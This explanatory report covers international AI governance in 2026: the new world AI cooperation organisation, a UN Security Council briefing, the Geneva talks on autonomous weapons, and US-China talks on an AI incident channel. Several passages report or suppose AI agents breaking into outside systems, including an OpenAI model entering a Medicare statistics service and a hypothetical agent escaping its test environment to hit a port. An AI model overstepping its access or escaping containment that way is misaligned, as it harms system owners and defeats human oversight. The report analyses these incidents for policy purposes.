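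曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November and that China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said China would keep working to get the organisation running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. WAICO was therefore still being set up, with a treaty and a host city but no record of work to assess.

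The organisation's Council, which includes all members, will decide by consensus or, if that proves impossible, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) sees a problem in the early stages, because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two would make a quorum and could decide for the whole organisation. If all 38 founding members joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Countries that ratify early will have a disproportionate say in the Council's working rules.

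### The Security Council's briefing

France, which held the UN Security Council's presidency in September 2026, called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. The Council had first discussed AI in July 2023, when China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The 2026 briefing was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. Several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems had made the subject urgent.

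According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI was a matter for the UN Security Council, which deals with peace and security, because the technology gives more people access to dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to atomic energy and said that the international community must now regulate it, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*.

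Kratsios took the opposite view, saying that worries about control did not justify pausing development or constraining it with a new global governance structure. He offered to share the benefits of American technology with allies and partners. He accepted international dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. He warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI suppliers, condemned exclusive technology blocs and urged more open-source development, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). On safety, he asked for better oversight and emergency response, and for humans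 to keep the final decision over military uses.

France and China both argued for a UN role, but for different purposes. France stressed danger, while much of Fu's speech concerned access. Fu's demands also suit China's interests. Ending exclusive blocs would end the chip controls that hurt Chinese developers, and open models are one of the main ways those developers reach foreign users. That doesn't make the demands wrong, and many developing countries share them, but none of the demands about access would limit China's own laboratories.

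Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports more specific proposals from the witnesses. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted companies to share full records of their agents' actions, and worried most that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

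All four asked for more disclosure of incidents, which is probably the easiest demand to meet. The United States and China agreed on their own incident channel that same week.

Some other governments present were impatient. Liberia's ambassador argued that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, though he also warned against over-regulation. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 is a smaller group of major economies that includes both the United States and China.

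The Council can impose legal obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution. After Kratsios's speech, the Council seemed unlikely to limit frontier models soon. The Council returned to the wider subject on 24 November with a debate on conflict resolution and technological change, where Fu again called for unity, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

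### The American case against global governance

Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The administration gave its reasons in its 2025 action plan. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, the plan accuses many international efforts of promoting "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas" at odds with American values, and warns of the Chinese Communist Party's growing influence over them.

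The US government prefers to spread its technical standards through the technology exports in the same plan rather than through a treaty. In June 2026, the State Department presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, the US partnership on technology supply chains. Under Secretary Jacob Helberg said that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). This is also international cooperation, but the United States chooses the partners and largely sets the terms.

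The UN panel may not prescribe policy and the Dialogue only produces summaries, so the complaint about centralised control does not fit them. Kratsios's warning about drift is a better argument, because an advisory body led to a permanent panel and forum within two years, and many supporters hope these will lead to rules. Someone who thinks global rules would be harmful has good reason to resist early.

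China founded and hosts an AI organisation and was the first to ratify its treaty, so the United States is right that China uses institutions to gain influence. But when the United States opposes or avoids a forum, it leaves China more room to gain influence there.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complain that the UN is slow. Almost three years passed between the creation of the advisory body and the first Global Dialogue. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of the panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that governments could not review either until 2027 or 2028. The panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face attack shows that some work can move faster. Experts can publish quickly when they do not have to negotiate every sentence with governments, but binding rules still require that negotiation.

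A second weakness is that nearly everything is voluntary. Nighat Dad, a digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, pointed out in Stokel-Walker's article that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, can slow development down. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for cooperation in the week's speeches. But he also wanted every country to act at home by licensing AI systems, holding companies and executives liable for harm, and barring companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. These measures need no treaty, and barring companies would give countries without frontier developers some leverage. However, a small country acting alone could lose access to useful technology and barely affect the company.

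Defenders reply that voluntary texts can help lead to laws, and that the OECD's definition of AI and the Seoul commitments are examples. California now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks much like those companies first promised in Seoul. Agreeing on terms before anything is at stake also makes later negotiations easier. In both cases, though, a legislature with power over companies had to act, and no UN body has that power.

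The laboratories have often stayed away from UN discussions of AI. Oweke complained that technology companies call on governments to cooperate but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at these discussions. That has begun to change. Staff from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have joined a commission on AI set up by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology. Altman and Amodei went to the Security Council in person, though they came as guests and took on no new obligations.

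These bodies are most clearly useful to countries outside the race. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, who co-chaired the Dialogue, noted that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear falling too far behind to catch up. Most developing countries have no safety institute and no seat in the G7 or the OECD. The UN gives them independent evidence and a place to ask for training, computing power and warnings about incidents. Their interest has grown. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate raised AI, up from five in 2022. These countries cannot use the forum to slow the leaders down, but they can get help and information from it even if the race continues.

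### The initiatives compared

| Initiative | Members | Legal force | Concrete output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 individual experts | None; may not prescribe policy | Preliminary report and a brief on AI agents, 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members; 163 delegations in 2026 | None | Co-chairs' summary; second session in May 2027 |
| Security Council briefing, September 2026 | 15 Council members | None, though the Council can bind all states | Testimony and proposals |
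| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Varies; 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley, more than 80 countries in the New Delhi declaration | Voluntary | Safety report, company commitments, support for safety institutes |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Voluntary | Joint tests and shared methods |
| OECD principles | OECD members and other adherents | Voluntary | Definition of an AI system that lawmakers have adopted |
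| G7 Hiroshima Process | G7 | Voluntary | Code of conduct and company reports |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to countries worldwide | Binds states that ratify, once in force; exempts national security | Treaty text on AI and human rights |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | China alone | None | Statement of principles |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty; needs three ratifications | Founding agreement; organisation still being set up in November 2026 |

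## What has been agreed about military AI?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The Council of Europe's convention and the UN's new panel and forum all exclude it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and since 2023 they have also passed General Assembly resolutions and signed voluntary declarations. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an "instrument" and put off deciding whether it would be binding.

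Armed forces keep their systems secret, partly because an enemy who knows how targeting software works can learn to fool it. A state that accepted a limit would have to trust rivals whose software it could not examine. Even inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because software that finds diseased crops from the air differs little from software that finds tanks, and an update that leaves a drone looking the same could remove the step at which an operator approves each strike.

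Human approval also takes at least several seconds and needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. A force whose weapons wait for approval may lose to one whose weapons do not, so a government that would rather keep people in charge has reason to fear that its rival won't. How much this matters depends on the task. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but an air force that has spent two days planning a strike on a building loses almost nothing by having an officer approve it.

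### Autonomous weapons and human control

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, according to UN guidance cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). This excludes drones steered by a remote pilot and software that only recommends targets to an officer, though an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds provides little oversight. The definition does not require AI, and it covers some automatic guns that have defended ships since around 1980. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but not on a wide scale, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

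Critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition. It usually means that whoever orders an attack can predict what the weapon will do, limits what it may attack and where, can call it off in time, and answers for the result. The Geneva talks have used a softer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the title of a paper in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence over the weapon afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still influence it.

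In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to use armed drones to stop tanks from reaching a bridge. Before launch, the commander limits the drones to attacking tanks on one five-kilometre stretch of road for the next thirty minutes. A drone searches the road, and its software marks a shape as probably a tank. Someone or something must then check whether it is a tank, whether the crew has surrendered and whether civilians are nearby. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered. It also forbids attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The decision to fire follows the check, and there may then be a few seconds to turn the drone away.

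If an operator studies the drone's video and presses the button to attack, there is a human "in the loop". If the drone attacks unless the operator stops it, the operator is "on the loop". The protection this gives depends on how many drones the operator is watching and how long each one waits before attacking. In a fully autonomous attack, the commander's instructions before launch are the last human decision.

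Those instructions still matter a great deal, because software has far fewer chances to go wrong in thirty minutes over an empty desert road than in a week of hunting "military vehicles" across a populated province. Many proposals therefore restrict the types of target, the area and the duration instead of requiring a person to approve every shot. Jamming creates a borderline case when an operator picks out a tank, the radio link fails, and software steers the drone for the last kilometre. The drone arguably falls outside the definition because a person selected the target, but nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the tank.

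### The Geneva talks

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, which armies had not yet put into general use. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite this as a precedent. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

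Governments discussed lethal autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to such weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

The task of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts has grown slowly. In 2021 governments told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that a diplomat called a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The experts finished a text defining lethal autonomous weapons in early September 2026,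 a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By then, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties to the convention, just over half, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Guterres asked delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

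*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". By Friday night the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three both had been removed. The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028.

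Russia's stated reason was that humanitarian law already governs these weapons. It also cited its earlier paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its chief delegate reportedly added that Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. JURIST reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions.

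Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although she conceded that it could also be viewed negatively. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". The result is a defeat for the countries that wanted a treaty. The experts must now "elaborate" a whole instrument, whereas in 2021 governments told them to "elaborate" only "possible measures". But any party can still block that instrument in 2028, so the new mandate keeps a binding protocol possible without making one much more likely.

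### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. It has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, each time in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in full session.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | Main request |
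|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of governments and others |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | That the Geneva experts finish their text, with a view to future negotiations |

In October 2026 the committee approved a fourth resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

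The United Nations recorded that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the first resolution in committee. India has long argued that the CCW is the right forum and that a parallel process would weaken it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) reports that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no in 2024, while India abstained, as did China and Israel. Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania also abstained, probably because they did not want to prejudge weapons they might need against Russia.

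The United States supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third. It also went from supporting to opposing a broader resolution on military AI, which the committee approved in November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation argued that the text could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution mainly called for more discussion, including a three-day meeting in 2026, so Washington was objecting to where talks might lead, as Kratsios did at the Security Council ten months later. The United States also voted against a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, although Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed a year earlier that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

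### The military AI summits and the Political Declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. They cover all military uses of AI, including intelligence and logistics, and produce voluntary texts. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first text, a general call for responsible use and further discussion. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which covered legal reviews, risk assessments and appropriate human involvement.

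At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text. It listed 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and exchanges of information about national oversight where security allows. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, perhaps because Washington objects to global governance and China prefers UN forums. Delegates attributed some of the hesitation to strained relations between Washington and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

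The US government launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague and revised it that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but not China or Russia. They agree to review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, train the people who operate it, and test each system for clearly defined uses. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The declaration bans no weapon and provides for no monitoring. A competent army would want most of its measures anyway, since an unpredictable weapon endangers its own side. The declaration is therefore easy to keep, but it doesn't require any state to give up an advantage.

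### A ban, existing law or voluntary norms?

Few supporters of a treaty want to ban every autonomous weapon. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Such a treaty could still allow automatic missile defences. Supporters argue that software cannot reliably tell whether a soldier is surrendering, and that nobody is clearly responsible if it kills one who is. A treaty could also ease the problem of speed, because each state would know that its rivals had accepted the same limit.

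Opponents reply that no one could verify compliance, so honest states would give up an advantage that cheats would keep. This objection is serious for any rule about who approves a strike, but somewhat weaker for weapons built to hunt people, because investigators can sometimes recover and examine the wreckage. States also banned blinding lasers without any inspection system, but those lasers mattered far less to armies than autonomous drones do.

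Supporters of relying on existing law point out that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The United States has also argued that more accurate targeting could spare civilians, so a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Most governments at the review conference answered that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The law does not specify how precisely a commander must be able to predict which vehicle the software will choose an hour after launch. Lawyers could settle that by interpretation, but states review their own weapons, usually in secret, and will probably reach different answers. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes draft articles from Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others that try to bridge this gap by deriving prohibitions from humanitarian law.

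Voluntary norms are quicker to write and easier to update than treaties. The argument that they can also attract military powers that would never sign a treaty became weaker in February 2026, when the United States declined to endorse a set of voluntary norms at the A Coruña summit. American diplomats nevertheless recommended voluntary norms that November, and their government may still favour norms that it wrote itself, such as the Political Declaration.

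Treaty supporters could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined that treaty, and its members destroyed tens of millions of mines. However, the United States, Russia and China never signed, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would withdraw, citing the threat from Russia.

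## What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI risks, to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. They have signed no AI treaty, and neither has accepted a limit on what its companies may build. The two governments usually publish separate accounts of their meetings, and the differences between these accounts show that much remains unsettled.

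### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the talks' failure to who attended. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. That is probably only part of the explanation. The United States had been restricting China's access to chips since 2022, and that dispute would have been in the background even if both sides had sent engineers.

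Biden and Xi got further in Lima that November, when both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the clearest commitment between the two countries, because it covers one decision and both sides put it in writing. It isn't binding, and neither country can check the other's command system. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's, because each already thought it unwise to let software launch nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI in the systems that warn their presidents of an attack.

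### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments held no further AI talks until Trump's second year in office. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations so they could repair their systems. None was Chinese, and Dario Amodei refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

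Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restrictions, writes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They then began to worry that American firms would have powerful hacking tools while China's telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. This gave Beijing its own reason to want an understanding about misuse and crisis communication.

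Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that they had discussed "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The two governments had not publicly agreed on what such guardrails would cover, and they signed no text on AI.

The two governments also described the outcome differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue". A dialogue requires officials to meet, but not to agree on practices as they would in a protocol.

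The summit also created a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* describes the board as a way to bargain over less sensitive goods while leaving out AI and advanced chips. Trade negotiators nevertheless ended up handling the AI talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University, diplomatic and science officials had handled the first round, but the trade negotiators already met often and had a stable channel. The arrangement gives the AI talks regular meetings but also ties them to the state of the tariff dispute.

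### Washington, September 2026

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's Commerce Ministry described this round of trade talks as including the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade mechanism, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit three days later. Both governments then published the outcome, in wording that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

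| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported. Chinese officials continued to call it AI, including in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Because "super intelligence" has a narrower meaning outside the Trump administration, officials will have to agree on which systems the dialogue covers before they can decide which incidents to report.

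Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than a friendship between two leaders.

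The governments also disagree about how the dialogue fits into global AI governance. When a reporter asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for the world, Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the UN that same week, Trump had rejected global control of AI. He can treat talks with Beijing as a substitute for global rules, while Beijing presents them as an addition. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails even between the two countries because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

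### Did the November dialogue meet?

Chinese negotiators ran short of time in September and planned to take up specific problems in November, according to *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. They wanted to define what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, and to settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would follow if it failed to do so. More broadly, they wanted to bring more countries into the discussion.

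Neither government said when this would happen. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, about the date and how senior the officials would be, and she referred the reporter to the responsible department. Two weeks later, unnamed sources described AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

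On 10 November two members of Trump's cabinet gave different impressions of progress. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, and called the subject "still a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. A week later, when the dialogue still had no separate date, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary had listed neither subject.

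Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate November session or published any result from one. Rubio described technical conversations, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the "next exchange" may have taken place in a loose sense. But the definitions and reporting rules on the Chinese list have not appeared. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

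### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

The main AI news from Shenzhen came from a television interview. Back in the United States on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on the role of humans in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He worded the agreement in three ways:

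- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version could cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. The last covers only the decision to start a large operation, which governments already have good reason to leave to humans. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used for nuclear weapons. A commander who tells a group of drones which road to patrol and then lets them pick their targets has been involved. On the narrowest reading, neither army would have to change anything.

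*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Without an agreed text, Chinese officers cannot tell which of Bessent's versions Washington considers binding, and the Americans have the same difficulty with Beijing. But the understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, and diplomats could use it as a starting point for a written definition.

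That same week, American diplomats at the Geneva review conference were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. The two positions are consistent if the United States will endorse human involvement as a principle but will not let other countries turn it into law.

### How an incident channel would work

The governments have published no procedure for the incident channel. It would need to work if, for example, an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and broke into the computers of a Chinese port.

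Someone has to detect the intrusion, whether the company finds it in its logs or the port's engineers notice that cranes have stopped responding. Washington can send a warning only if the company tells it about the intrusion. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between two governments would not have shortened that delay, so companies would also need a duty to report quickly to their own government.

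Officials must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would have to give. A low threshold would produce so many alerts that the recipient might ignore an important one, while a high one could delay the first alert until after the port has closed. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote down a threshold in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but engineers may need days to establish that an AI agent acted without instructions.

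The government whose models caused the incident would send the notice, since Bessent spoke of either country swiftly notifying the other about its own models. He did not say which office would send it. The rule fits closed models better than open ones. If a criminal in a third country modifies a Chinese open model and attacks an American hospital, the developer may know nothing about it, and Beijing may not regard the attack as its incident.

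The country receiving an alert has to be willing to answer. China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the AI channel. If trade officials receive the alert about the port, they will have to find someone who can interpret it and someone with the authority to act.

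The response to an alert is the least developed part. China would want to disconnect the port's computers, find out how the agent got in, and judge whether the intrusion was really an accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An alert reduces that danger only if the recipient believes it. But a government that had ordered a hack could also call it an accident, and an honest government may withhold technical details that would expose its company's secrets or its own weaknesses.

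Commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline of 1963 carried written messages, and the agreement that created it specified the cable route, the teleprinters and the encoding equipment. The AI channel has no comparable public description yet.

### New restrictions in the same weeks

The US Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips three days before the leaders met, and the rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence.

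China has been reluctant to buy even the chips that the United States allows it to buy. Shortly before the May summit, the United States cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had shipped by the time Trump left Beijing. Lee describes a dispute in China between officials who want more compute for AI companies and security officials who do not want to depend on American technology. By November, Bessent was reporting few orders.

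The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. When a reporter asked on 16 November whether the agreement would affect the summit, Mao repeated China's objection to exclusive groups.

Bessent argued that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Separating military talks from competition has practical value, since the leaders still met and discussed military AI in the week of the chip rule. The separation is harder for Chinese officials who must decide whether to believe an American warning, because they know that Washington is also trying to limit their country's compute.

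### Are narrow talks the right scale?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay small. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly and share what they know about a few dangers: hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would test its models or adopt safeguards for its own reasons and tell the other what worked, without bargaining. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "parallel" action.

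This approach suits two governments that distrust each other, because neither has to rely on the other's promises. MacCarthy and Schonander would also exclude subjects that would probably make the talks fail: chip controls, Chinese access to the best American models, and any pressure on China to give up open models. Nearly all Chinese models are open, so the Chinese government would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry. Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggested starting with nonsensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes, but warned that distrust could hinder even that.

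Others want the talks to do more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans are too ambitious until the two countries have built some trust.

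Narrow talks leave the AI race untouched. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Parallel action cannot produce such a commitment, because it works only for steps that help a country whatever its rival does. Checking whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon meets that condition, but delaying a more capable model usually doesn't, because a country that waits alone may lose its lead. A government that fears falling behind would want a promise in return and a way to check it, and MacCarthy and Schonander deliberately leave out such bargains.

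That is a reason to keep expectations of the talks modest, but not to abandon them. If the two countries keep racing, they will have more need of a way to tell an accident from an attack. Before they could negotiate limits, they would also need common definitions and tests, which technical experts can work on now. The risk is that leaders treat the talks as a reason to do nothing else. Trump came close to this in September, when he accepted the channel but resisted new guardrails.

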